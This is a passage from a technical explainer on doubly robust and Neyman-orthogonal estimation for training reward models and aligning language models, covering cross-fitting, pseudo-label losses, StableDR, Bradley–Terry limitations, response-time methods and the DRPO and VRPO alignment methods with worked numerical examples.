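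### When both models are nearly right

The bias formula also implies that if both models are nearly right, the bias is the product of two small numbers. This probably matters more here than the guarantee that needs one exactly correct model, because a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices will never be exactly correct.

If the errors in the two wrong models from before shrink to a tenth of their original size, the outcome model predicts 0.89 for experts and 0.44 for casual raters, and the propensity model predicts 0.77 and 0.23. The table gives the large-sample bias for these errors and for errors a hundredth of the original size.

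| Size of both models' errors | Bias, outcome model alone | Bias, weighting alone | Bias, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| One tenth | +0.015 | −0.0086 | +0.0028 |
| One hundredth | +0.0015 | −0.0013 | +0.00003 |

Reducing the errors from a tenth to a hundredth of their original size cuts the bias of the outcome model alone by a factor of 10 and the bias of the doubly robust estimator by a factor of about 90.

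This matters because the error in flexible models shrinks slowly as the sample grows. The random error in an average over $n$ raters shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) explain in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* that machine-learning methods typically can't match this rate because they use regularisation. Regularisation limits a model's complexity to stop it from fitting noise, but it introduces a bias that shrinks more slowly than the random error.

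Suppose a model's error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of raters. With 16 times as many raters, the random error falls to a quarter of its size, but the model's error only halves. If an estimate relied on this model alone, its confidence intervals would narrow faster than its bias shrinks, so they would be misleading. The bias of a doubly robust estimate depends on the product of two models' errors. If each error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, the product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, as fast as the random error. If both errors shrink slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the bias becomes negligible compared with the random error.

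The exponents of the two models' convergence rates must sum to more than one half. If the propensity model's error shrinks like $n^{-0.4}$, the outcome model's error only has to shrink faster than $n^{-0.1}$. This suits preference data fairly well, because it may be much easier to learn who labels what than which of two texts people will like.

**Neyman orthogonality** is the general name for this insensitivity to small errors, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the idea in 1959. Let $\psi(W;\theta,\eta)$ be a score, meaning a function of the data $W$ whose average is zero at the true target $\theta_0$ and the true nuisance models $\eta_0$. The score is orthogonal if moving the nuisance models slightly away from the truth, in any direction, has no first-order effect on that average:

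$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi\big(W;\theta_0,\eta_0+t(\eta-\eta_0)\big)\big]\Big|_{t=0}=0$$

For AIPW, the score is the bracketed term in the estimator minus $\theta$. If the fitted models are $\hat m=m+th$ and $\hat e=e+tk$, where $h$ and $k$ are the directions of the errors, the bias formula becomes

$$\text{bias} = t^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h\,k}{e+tk}\right]$$

The doubly robust estimator's bias has no term proportional to $t$, so its derivative at $t = 0$ is zero. If we use the outcome model alone, the bias is $t\,\mathbb{E}[h]$, whose derivative $\mathbb{E}[h]$ is generally nonzero.

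AIPW has both orthogonality and double robustness, so the two are easy to mix up. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) emphasises that orthogonality is a local property. Orthogonality protects against small errors in both models, whereas double robustness protects against an error of any size in one of them.

Double robustness is also a weaker guarantee when the models are flexible. If the outcome model converges to the wrong function, its factor in the bias never shrinks to zero, so the product shrinks only as fast as the propensity model's error. Kennedy points out that the estimate then generally converges more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. It still converges to the true value, but the usual confidence intervals are no longer valid. This slowdown doesn't occur with simple parametric models.

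Similar results exist for models trained by gradient descent, as reward models are. In *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances*, Yu, Mehta and colleagues (2025) bound how far the trained parameters end up from the best ones when the loss contains estimated nuisance models. The nuisance error enters their bound to the fourth power if the loss is orthogonal, but only squared if it isn't. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 therefore contributes 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Their proof assumes the loss is strongly convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural network losses generally aren't, so the result can guide work on reward models but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

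### Keeping the labels apart

The proof assumed that the models were fitted on separate data. In practice a developer has one dataset, and using it both to fit the models and to compute the correction can undo the protection against one wrong model.

Suppose the recorded traits are detailed enough for an outcome model to distinguish every rater. The model memorises the label of each rater in its training data and predicts 0.8 for everyone else. If the developer evaluates it on the same raters, every residual is zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is 0.80, even though the propensities are right. If the developer instead uses raters the model wasn't trained on, it predicts 0.8 for all of them. The residuals are then nonzero, and the correction lowers the estimate to 0.65.

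Kennedy calls this double use of the data "double-dipping". The remedy is sample splitting, which means fitting the nuisance models on one part of the data and computing the estimate on another. Done once, this wastes much of the data. Cross-fitting avoids the waste by rotating the parts:

1. Divide the raters at random into $K$ groups, for instance five.
2. For each group, fit the outcome and propensity models on all the other groups.
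3. Compute the AIPW estimate for the group with those models.
4. Average the $K$ estimates, weighted by group size.

Every rater contributes to the final average, but the models that the developer applies to each rater are trained only on other raters' labels. It seems important to split preference data by rater rather than by label, because one person may label hundreds of comparisons. If the split were by label, a model could learn a person's tastes from one group and use them in another.

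Chernozhukov and colleagues show that even slight overfitting can cause serious bias. They construct an outcome model that is extremely accurate, but its predictions are shifted very slightly towards each observed outcome in its training data. Its error shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, which is normally more than fast enough. Yet without sample splitting, the bias grows without limit relative to the random error as $n$ increases. In their simulation, cross-fitting with two halves removed the bias and left the spread of the estimates about the same.

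An older alternative to sample splitting is to restrict the complexity of the nuisance models using Donsker conditions. These can rule out even common methods such as random forests, and it's hard to see how a fine-tuned language model would satisfy them. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate the benefit of splitting with earlier work on regressions in which only $s$ of many candidate variables matter. The theory required $s^2$ to be much smaller than the number of observations, $n$, but with splitting it is enough for $s$ to be much smaller than $n$. For 10,000 observations, this relaxes the requirement from well under 100 relevant variables to well under 10,000.

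Kennedy traces sample splitting in this field back to the 1970s. Chernozhukov and colleagues added a general recipe, called double or debiased machine learning, which combines an orthogonal score with cross-fitting and works with almost any learning method. The main drawback is computing time, since with five groups a developer has to train each nuisance model five times.

### How precise can the estimate be?

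Even with perfect nuisance models, the estimate varies with which raters happen to be in the sample and what they choose. The efficiency bound is the smallest variance that any estimator can achieve in large samples without assuming a particular form for the nuisance models. It extends the Cramér–Rao bound, which applies to models with a fixed set of parameters. Knowing more about the data can't make estimation harder, so each simple model that contains the truth gives a lower limit on the variance. The efficiency bound is the highest of these limits.

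Kennedy shows that for an average with missing outcomes, the bound is the variance of the efficient influence function

$$\varphi = m(C)+\frac{R}{e(C)}\big(L-m(C)\big)-\psi$$

divided by $n$. This is the AIPW formula again, minus the target. If both nuisance models converge fast enough, AIPW with cross-fitting reaches the bound. For a yes-or-no label, the variance works out as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{e}\right]+\operatorname{Var}(m)$$

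The first part comes from the randomness of individual choices, which matters more where labels are scarce. The second comes from random variation in the number of experts in the sample. In the example, the total is 0.656 + 0.063 = 0.719. With 1,000 raters, the standard error is 0.027 and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.60 to 0.70. The corresponding interval for the long answer's lead in reward is 0.40 to 0.86, well below the estimate of 1.39 from the raw labels.

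Weighting alone, with the known propensities, has a variance of 1.14, so it would need 59% more raters for the same precision. AIPW with a wrong outcome model that predicts 0.8 for everyone has a variance of 1.04. Even a poor outcome model helps a little here, although Bang and Robins warn that a very bad one can make the estimate less precise than weighting alone. With only two kinds of rater, using propensities estimated from the data instead of the known ones would remove these differences, but with many traits it generally wouldn't. A developer who assumes a particular form for the outcome model can sometimes do better than the bound if that form is right, but loses the protection if it is wrong.

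The developer can also use the formula to decide whom to ask for more labels. Casual raters' choices account for 0.6 of the 0.719, because only one in five of them labels the comparison. Getting 100 more casual raters per 1,000 to label it would double their rate to 0.4 and reduce the variance by 42%, while getting the 100 remaining experts to label it would reduce the variance by less than 2%.

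## How can a reward model's training loss be made doubly robust?

The doubly robust estimator recovers one number, such as the share of all raters who would choose the long answer in a given comparison. A reward model has to cover every comparison, and nearly every comparison in a text dataset is unique. A developer can't compute a separate corrected average for each comparison because each usually has only one label.

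The training loss is an average, so the doubly robust estimator can be applied to it. For any candidate reward model, the developer wants to know the average loss if every rater had labelled every comparison. Most of those labels are missing, so the developer uses the doubly robust estimator to estimate this average, then looks for the reward model with the lowest estimated loss. Researchers on recommender systems already train models this way, because users rate only a few items and mostly ones they like. *StableDR* (Li, Zheng and Wu, 2022) calls the average loss over all pairs of users and items the ideal loss, and describes doubly robust methods as the dominant way to approximate it.

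Statisticians who estimate how a treatment effect varies between people often correct the data instead of the loss. *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects* (2020) computes a doubly robust "pseudo-outcome" for each person, then fits a regression to these pseudo-outcomes on a separate part of the data. For a reward model trained with cross-entropy, correcting the labels is equivalent to correcting the loss.

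### When ordinary training is enough

Missing labels don't always distort a reward model. Without confounding, the expected choice rate among the people who label a comparison is correct, even if few people label it. If these rates fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model is flexible enough to match them all, ordinary training is consistent, although it needs more data to learn from rare comparisons.

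Weighting can still matter if the reward model is too simple. Suppose 100 extra words add one point of reward on technical questions and subtract one point on casual questions, so raters choose the longer answer 73% and 27% of the time, respectively. Half of all prompts are technical, but they receive 80% of the labels. A reward model that can recognise the topic learns +1 and −1 whatever the mix of labels. A model that only counts words must learn a single effect for both topics, which is 0.57 from the labels as collected and zero if weighting restores the equal mix. Both values are wrong for each topic, but zero is the better compromise across all prompts. This problem is probably minor for a fully fine-tuned language model and bigger for a small network on top of a frozen language model.

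Rater traits are a problem for even the most flexible reward model. It scores a prompt and an answer without any information about the rater, so it has to average over raters, and ordinary training averages over the ones who labeled. In the earlier example with experts and casual raters, the model's predicted preference for the long answer converges to 80%, but the share among all raters is 65%. If the developer added the trait as an input, ordinary training would be consistent for each group. But reinforcement learning usually needs one score per answer, so the developer would still have to decide how to average the groups.

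### Correcting the loss by correcting the label

Write $\Delta = r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y')$ for the reward model's lead for the first answer. The cross-entropy loss on a label $L$ is

$$\ell(L,\Delta) = -L\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-L)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = \log(1+e^{\Delta})-L\Delta$$

The label appears only in the last term, and the loss is linear in it. The doubly robust estimate of the loss for one rater and one comparison starts with the loss on the outcome model's prediction $\hat m$ and adds a weighted correction if the rater supplied a label:

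$$\ell(\hat m,\Delta)+\frac{R}{\hat e}\big[\ell(L,\Delta)-\ell(\hat m,\Delta)\big]$$

Inside the brackets, the two logarithms cancel and leave $-(L-\hat m)\Delta$. The whole expression is therefore

$$\log(1+e^{\Delta})-\tilde L\,\Delta = \ell(\tilde L,\Delta), \qquad \tilde L=\hat m+\frac{R}{\hat e}(L-\hat m)$$

This loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the pseudo-label $\tilde L$ in place of the label. A developer can compute the pseudo-labels once, using cross-fitting, and leave the rest of the training code nearly unchanged. Raters who didn't label a comparison still contribute to the loss, with the outcome model's prediction as their pseudo-label.

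The table shows the pseudo-labels for the long answer when the propensities are right (0.8 for experts and 0.2 for casual raters) but the outcome model wrongly predicts 0.8 for everyone.

| Rater | Choice | Number per 1,000 raters | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Long answer | 360 | 1.05 |
| Expert | Short answer | 40 | −0.20 |
| Casual | Long answer | 40 | 1.80 |
| Casual | Short answer | 60 | −3.20 |
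| Either | No label | 500 | 0.80 |

The pseudo-labels average 0.65, the correct share. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-\tilde L$, so a flexible reward model minimizes the average loss when its predicted choice rate equals the average pseudo-label, which here gives a lead of $\Delta = 0.62$. By the bias formula, the average pseudo-label is correct for any comparison where at least one nuisance model is correct.

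Yu and colleagues estimate relative risks using a cross-entropy loss with similar pseudo-labels, and show that this loss is Neyman-orthogonal. They also suggest that making the gradient orthogonal may be easier than making the loss orthogonal. The choice hardly matters in reward modelling, because the correction enters the gradient only through $\tilde L$.

Most preference datasets need a small adjustment. If one person out of 1,000 labels each comparison, the literal propensities are around 0.001 and the weights around 1,000. However, if every comparison receives exactly one label, the only thing to correct is which kind of rater supplied it. The pseudo-label then becomes

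$$\tilde L=\bar m+w\,(L-\hat m), \qquad w=\frac{P(C)}{P(C\mid x,y,y')}$$

where $\bar m$ is the outcome model's average prediction over all raters, and $w$ compares a trait's share among all raters with its share among those who label this kind of comparison. In the example, experts are half of all raters but supply 80% of the labels, so their weight is 0.625, and the weight for casual raters is 2.5. The average is still 0.65, and the most extreme pseudo-label is −1.2 instead of −3.2.

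### Pseudo-labels outside the range 0 to 1

A pseudo-label of −3.2 makes the loss unbounded below. It arises when a casual rater chose the short answer and the outcome model predicted 0.8: $0.8+(0-0.8)/0.2=-3.2$. The loss on this sample is $\log(1+e^{\Delta})+3.2\Delta$. With a real label of 0, the loss would approach zero as $\Delta$ falls, but with −3.2 it keeps dropping by about 3.2 for each further point, reaching about −32 at $\Delta=-10$.

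The loss has a minimum when averaged over many raters, because the average pseudo-label is 0.65. But a large network can distinguish almost every comparison in a text dataset, and the same comparison may have few other pseudo-labels to offset this one. Training could then keep increasing the gap between the two rewards until regularisation or early stopping limits it.

This loss is still convex in $\Delta$, because all of its curvature comes from the logarithm. Van der Laan, Carone and Luedtke (2024) point out in *Combining T-learner and DR-learning* that other orthogonal losses can be non-convex. Some amount to logistic regression with negative weights, which much standard software doesn't accept.

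Clipping the pseudo-labels to the range from 0 to 1, an obvious fix, removes the propensities from the estimate, because it keeps the observed labels as they are and fills in the rest with the outcome model. In the example, the 400 raters who chose the long answer get 1, the 100 who chose the short one get 0, and the other 500 get 0.8. The average is 0.80, the same confounded rate that the method was meant to correct.

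*StableDR* keeps the weights under control in a different way. It trains on a weighted average of the losses on labelled samples,

$$\hat{\mathcal L}_{\text{SDR}}=\frac{\sum_i (R_i/\hat e_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_i R_i/\hat e_i}$$

and uses the outcome model only to adjust the propensities. The adjustment requires the predicted losses, weighted in the same way, to have the same average among the labelled samples as among all samples. Suppose the outcome model is right but the propensity model starts at 0.5 for everyone. The predictions average 0.65 over all raters and 0.80 over those who labelled. To bring the second figure down to 0.65, each casual rater's label has to count four times as much as an expert's, which is the correct ratio. If the propensities are right to begin with, the condition already holds in large samples, even with a poor outcome model.

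The estimator is therefore doubly robust in large samples. Each normalised weight lies between 0 and 1, so the loss can't become negative, and Li and colleagues prove that its bias and variance stay bounded however small the propensities are. But training is more complicated. The predicted losses change whenever the main model changes, so the algorithm has to keep updating the outcome, propensity and main models in turn.

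Van der Laan and colleagues' method, EP-learning (for "efficient plug-in"), instead adjusts the outcome model's predictions until the doubly robust correction is close to zero for every function the main model could represent. The main model then trains on the adjusted predictions alone. For a single comparison, Bang and Robins's extra predictor makes this adjustment, and in the example every training label then lies between 0 and 1. In simulations of treatment effects and relative risks, EP-learning outperformed the standard doubly robust learner. It's unclear how well the adjustment would work when the main model is a language model, which can represent an enormous range of reward functions.

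### Bradley–Terry is a third model

The reward model also depends on a third model, Bradley–Terry, and neither the propensity model nor the outcome model can correct for errors in it.

In the example, 90% of experts and 40% of casual raters choose the long answer. These rates correspond to reward leads of 2.20 and −0.41, which average 0.90. The doubly robust loss instead averages the choice rates to 65%, then converts that to a lead of 0.62. Both numbers are reasonable summaries of the raters, but a developer who wants the average of people's rewards would get the wrong answer from the doubly robust loss, even with perfect nuisance models and unlimited data.

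With three answers, there may be no rewards that fit the average choices. Suppose there is also a medium-length answer, and each step up in length raises the reward by 2.20 for experts and lowers it by 0.41 for casual raters. Bradley–Terry then holds exactly within each group.

| Comparison | Experts | Casual raters | Average over all raters | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long over medium | 90% | 40% | 65% | 60% |
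| Medium over short | 90% | 40% | 65% | 60% |
| Long over short | 99% | 31% | 65% | 70% |

Two leads of 0.62 should add up to 1.24, so 78% should choose the long answer over the short one. Only 65% do, because experts were already nearly unanimous and couldn't move much further. The last column shows the closest fit if all three comparisons are equally common.

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail because preferences don't follow its logistic curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that the chance of choosing an answer rises with how much its reward exceeds the other answer's, and estimates the curve's shape from the data. The method trains the language model directly, with the reward implicit in how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The data can't determine the reward's scale, because a change in the unknown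 curve can offset any change in scale. A fixed limit on how far the model may move from the original sets the scale instead.

One version finds the best-fitting rising curve for each candidate language model. It is consistent, but its loss can be hard to optimise. A second version estimates the curve by regressing choices on the current leads, and orthogonality makes the effect of errors in the curve scale with their square. A third treats the task as a ranking problem and doesn't estimate the curve. Kallus tested them on synthetic data and on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, and describes the experiments as a proof of concept.

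An unknown curve doesn't help with mixed groups of raters, though. The lead of long over short is the sum of two positive leads, each with a 65% win rate, so any rising curve would put long over short at 65% or more. The exact average in the table is 64.8%. The orthogonality here is also unrelated to confounding, since the nuisance is the curve and not the propensity. Another option is to drop the reward function and optimise how often a language model's answers would win, as *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) does.

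### Using response times

An orthogonal reward loss doesn't have to involve propensities. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) builds one using the time people take to choose. If 99% of raters choose the same answer, it is hard to tell from their choices whether they prefer it strongly or very strongly. Psychologists have found that people decide faster when their preference is stronger, so response times can help distinguish the two.

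They use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two answers accumulates with random noise, at an average speed equal to the reward difference $r$, until it reaches one of two thresholds. The choice $Y$ is +1 or −1 depending on the threshold, and $T$ is the time it takes. Choices then follow Bradley–Terry (with rewards on half the usual scale), and there is a simple identity:

$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

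The expected time $t=\mathbb{E}[T]$ is a nuisance model here. A simple loss such as $(Y-r\,\hat t\,)^2$ passes any error in $\hat t$ straight on to the reward. The orthogonal version also uses a rough first estimate of the reward, $\tilde r$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y-(T-\hat t\,)\,\tilde r-r\,\hat t\,\big)^2\Big]$$

If $r$ can take any value for each comparison, setting the derivative to zero gives

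$$\hat r-r_0=\frac{(t_0-\hat t\,)(r_0-\tilde r)}{\hat t}$$

where the subscript 0 marks the true values. The error is again a product, so it vanishes if either the time model or the first estimate of the reward is right. Suppose the true reward difference is 1, the predicted time is 10% too high and the first estimate is 0.9. The simple loss gives 0.909 and the orthogonal one 0.991.

The gain in precision can be large. According to their variance formulas, if 95% of people make the same choice, a developer who uses only choices would need about 3.2 times as many labels as one who also uses response times. If 99.75% do, the developer would need about 33 times as many.

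Sawarni and colleagues tested the loss on synthetic data and image preferences. Text may be harder because people need time to read before deciding. Unless the developer subtracts reading time, the extra time needed to read a long answer looks like hesitation and shrinks the estimated reward difference. Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in the amount subtracted have only a second-order effect. The method also assumes that all raters share one reward function, unless the model's inputs capture how they differ, so it doesn't correct for which raters labelled which comparisons.

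### A test on simulated copying

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* directly compares ordinary and doubly robust losses for reward models on three public datasets with ratings of single answers. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain quality ratings, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains safety ratings. The researchers split the ratings at the median to get a true preference for each answer, liked or disliked. They then simulated users who sometimes copy an answer they like and never copy one they dislike. Finally, they trained small networks on top of a frozen reward model to recover the true preferences from the copying alone.

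The table shows $R^2$ on test data with the true preferences, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. ImplicitRM is the method the researchers propose.

| Training loss | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (not copied = disliked) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
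| Stabilised doubly robust (*StableDR*) | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The plain doubly robust loss did worse than the naive one on two of the three datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, though, its average absolute error was much smaller, at 0.187 against 0.289. It seems to have been closer most of the time but made some very large errors, which $R^2$ penalises heavily. Extreme weights could cause this, and the stabilised version beat the naive loss on all three datasets.

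The theory's conditions didn't hold here, so these results don't contradict it. The doubly robust baselines treated every uncopied answer as disliked. Suppose 60% of users like an answer and half of those copy it. The labels are then 30% ones and 70% zeros, and the outcome model learns to predict 0.3. The residuals around 0.3 average zero, so the correction is zero whatever the propensities are. Reweighting can't recover the 60% because the labels for users who liked the answer but didn't copy it are wrong rather than missing.

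Whether simulated users gave feedback also depended on their true preference. Before some random masking, users who liked an answer always reacted to it, and users who disliked it reacted half the time. No propensity model based on the text alone can account for this, because users who liked an answer and users who disliked it react at different rates to the same text.

ImplicitRM addresses the mislabelling by estimating, for each answer that wasn't copied, the probability that the user liked it but didn't act. Its proof assumes that liking and acting are independent given the text, so the simulation violates its conditions too. Even if they are independent, the copy rate gives only the product of the probability of liking and the probability of acting. A copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users like the answer and half of them act, or that 30% like it and all of them act, and ImplicitRM's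 likelihood is the same in both cases. The method is unbiased if its estimated probabilities are right, but the data alone can't ensure that they are.

ImplicitRM's strong results may partly reflect the simulation. The masking was random, so a liked answer seems to have had the same chance of being copied whatever it contained. Copy rates would then be proportional to the true preferences, and a method could gain much of its $R^2$ just by getting the scale right. Consistent with this, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive loss on UltraFeedback shrank from about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the answers they liked to 0.10 when they copied 90%. Real users copy emails more readily than one-line facts, so the methods could rank differently with them.

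The better reward models led to safer language models. Researchers used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, then had an AI judge rate its responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The judge rated 83.8% of responses as safe with the naive reward model, 88.5% with the stabilised doubly robust loss, and 92.6% with ImplicitRM. The test didn't include the plain doubly robust loss.

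### When feedback is both missing and wrong

*CausalRM* combines its propensity weights with a correction for wrong labels. It replaces the usual loss with one that equals the noise-free loss on average, given a model of how errors arise. Its reported gains on two safety benchmarks are 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. (An unrelated method with the same name, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), tries to separate features that matter for reward from spurious ones such as length.)

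Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, which has several authors in common with *CausalRM*, worked out a doubly robust version of this combination for recommender systems. Let $\rho_{01}$ be the chance that the data record a liked item as disliked, and $\rho_{10}$ the chance of the opposite error. With cross-entropy, their corrected loss is again ordinary cross-entropy on an adjusted label:

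$$L_c=\frac{L-\rho_{10}}{1-\rho_{01}-\rho_{10}}$$

Suppose 65% of users like an answer, but 10% of likes are recorded as dislikes and 30% of dislikes as likes. The recorded share of likes is then 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 69%. The correction replaces each recorded like (1) with 1.17 and each recorded dislike (0) with −0.5, which returns the average to 65%.

To handle missing feedback as well, the developer replaces $L$ with $L_c$ in the doubly robust pseudo-label. The two corrections multiply, so the instability gets worse. The casual rater's pseudo-label, for example, would go from −3.2 to −5.7.

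The estimate is right if at least one of the two nuisance models is right, but the error rates must also be right. To estimate these rates, the method assumes that some items are certain to be liked and others certain to be disliked. If an item that everyone likes still gets 10% negative feedback, then $\rho_{01}$ must be 10%. In practice, the method relies on a fitted model's most extreme predictions, which are often its least reliable.

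The method also assumes that the error rates are the same for every item. This assumption would fail if, for example, users were more likely to upvote a long answer by mistake than a short one. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the rates differ from answer to answer. Such rates generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone, so *CleanRM* also needs a small set of clean labels, which a developer might get from experts or by asking several people about the same answer.

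## What do doubly robust alignment methods protect against?

Most published doubly robust alignment methods correct for which language model wrote the answers, whereas a doubly robust reward loss can correct for which raters labelled which comparisons. The alignment methods work on the policy, meaning the probabilities with which a language model gives each possible answer to a prompt. Their propensity is the probability that the reference policy, the model or mixture of models that wrote the dataset's answers, would write a given answer.

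*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* introduced DRPO (doubly robust preference optimisation). Several of the same researchers developed VRPO (variance-reduced preference optimisation) in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* had earlier introduced DR-CPO (doubly robust causal preference optimisation).

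| Method | Propensity | Outcome model | Data | Assumption about raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRPO | Chance that the reference policy writes an answer | Chance that a rater prefers one answer to another | Pairs | One preference function describes everyone; no rater traits |
| VRPO | Same as DRPO | An auxiliary preference model, more flexible than the reward model | Pairs | Same as DRPO |
| DR-CPO | Chance that an experiment shows a reader a given text | Average rating of a text | Single ratings | Readers come from the target population and get texts at random |

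### How DRPO scores a new policy

DRPO doesn't need a reward function. Its target is the chance that a new policy $\pi$ beats the reference policy when both answer the same prompt and a rater compares the results:

$$p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[g(X,Y,Y')\big],\qquad Y\sim\pi,\quad Y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $g(x,y,y')$ is the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. The reference policy wrote both answers in every recorded comparison, so no rater has judged the new policy's answers. DRPO fills this gap with an outcome model $\hat g$ and an estimated reference policy $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which enters through the weight $w(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. A comparison with label $L$ contributes

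$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(X,y,Y^{(a)})\big]+\frac12\big[w(Y^{(1)})-w(Y^{(2)})\big]\big(L-\hat g(X,Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)})\big)$$

and the estimate is the average over the dataset. In the first part, the new policy writes fresh answers, and the outcome model predicts how often they would beat the two recorded ones. The second part corrects these predictions with weighted residuals, as AIPW does.

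In the medical example, 70% of the recorded labels favour the detailed answer over the plain one. Suppose the reference policy writes each answer half the time and the new policy writes the detailed one 90% of the time. If identical answers split 50–50, these labels imply that the new policy wins 58% of the time.

Suppose the outcome model is useless and predicts 50% for every pair, so the first part is 0.50. The detailed answer has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the plain one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Half of all pairs contain one of each, and in those the correction averages ½ × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.16. Over all pairs it averages 0.08, which brings the estimate to 0.58. If the reference policy is also wrong, and is set to write the detailed answer 80% of the time, the estimate is 0.53. If the outcome model is right, the residuals average zero, so a wrong reference policy doesn't bias the estimate.

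The formula uses each pair in both orders, once with label $L$ and once with the answers swapped and label $1-L$. This adds no information about the rater, but it reduces variance. In the example, when both models are right, using both orders instead of one lowers DRPO's variance per comparison from 0.39 to 0.07. Much of that reduction comes from pairs of identical answers, which are rare in real text, so it would usually be smaller. With both orders, the estimator reaches the efficiency bound if both models converge fast enough.

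The bias has the same product form as before. The estimator's mean squared error exceeds the efficiency bound by some variance terms that vanish as the data grow, plus a term of order

$$\Big\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big\|^2\cdot\big\|\hat g-g\big\|^2$$

DRPO trains a language model by searching for the policy that maximizes the estimated win rate minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* proves that how far the trained policy falls short of the best available one depends on the product of the two errors, along with the size of the penalty and the complexity of the policy class.

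If Bradley–Terry holds, the proof extends to comparing DRPO with two standard methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that maximises a learned reward, and its bound contains the reward model's whole error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model, and its bound contains the reference policy's whole error. DRPO's bound contains only the product of these two errors. The bounds are upper limits, so DRPO could still do worse in a particular case.

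The researchers tested the estimator on IMDb film reviews. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on the reviews to serve as the reference policy, then used DPO to train a second policy to write positive reviews. A sentiment classifier provided the rewards, and they drew the labels from a Bradley–Terry model. This let them compute the second policy's true win rate, 0.681. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong outcome model, and the language model before fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy.

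Across 500 simulations, the error was far larger when both models were wrong than in the other three cases, and it hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. When both were right, the error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons. The test was repeated with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the typical error in the estimated win rate (the root mean squared error).

| Outcome model | Reference policy | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | 3,000 comparisons |
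|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.214 |

Having one correct model clearly helps, but the second row doesn't fit the theory well. If the error were purely random, it would fall from 0.137 to about 0.08 between 1,000 and 3,000 comparisons, but it falls only to 0.129. The likely cause is the cap of 100 on the weights, which leaves a bias that more data can't remove. An error of 0.129 is also large enough to make a policy that wins 60% of the time look like it loses more often than it wins.

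### VRPO mainly reduces variance

VRPO keeps the usual reward model (or DPO policy) and adds two terms to its training loss. Write $\Delta$ for the first answer's lead in reward and $\hat m$ for the auxiliary model's prediction of the label. The loss for one comparison is then

$$\ell(L,\Delta)-\ell(\hat m,\Delta)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{new pairs}}\big[\ell(\hat m^*,\Delta^*)\big]$$

where the asterisks mark new pairs of answers to the same prompt, which the reference policy generates and nobody labels. A developer who has the reference policy can generate as many of these as they like.

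The reference policy also generated the labelled pairs, so the two added terms cancel on average, and VRPO estimates the same reward model as ordinary training. It removes some of the random variation that comes from which answers the reference policy generated for the labelled set. That variation matters only if the average gradient differs between pairs. If the reward model can fit every choice rate exactly, each pair's average gradient is zero at the best parameters, and VRPO has no advantage in large samples. If the reward model is too simple or the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, VRPO needs fewer labels to reach the same imperfect reward model.

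Ye and colleagues describe double robustness as a by-product of this design, and it requires an extra condition. If the auxiliary model is right but the reference policy is wrong, the first two terms cancel on average, leaving the predicted loss on pairs generated by the wrong policy. Minimising this loss gives the right rewards only if the reward model can fit every pair, because otherwise the best fit depends on which pairs are common. But if the reward model can fit every pair, ordinary training of a separate reward model is already consistent and needs neither the auxiliary model nor the reference policy. For reward models, the guarantee therefore mostly means that the added terms do no harm.

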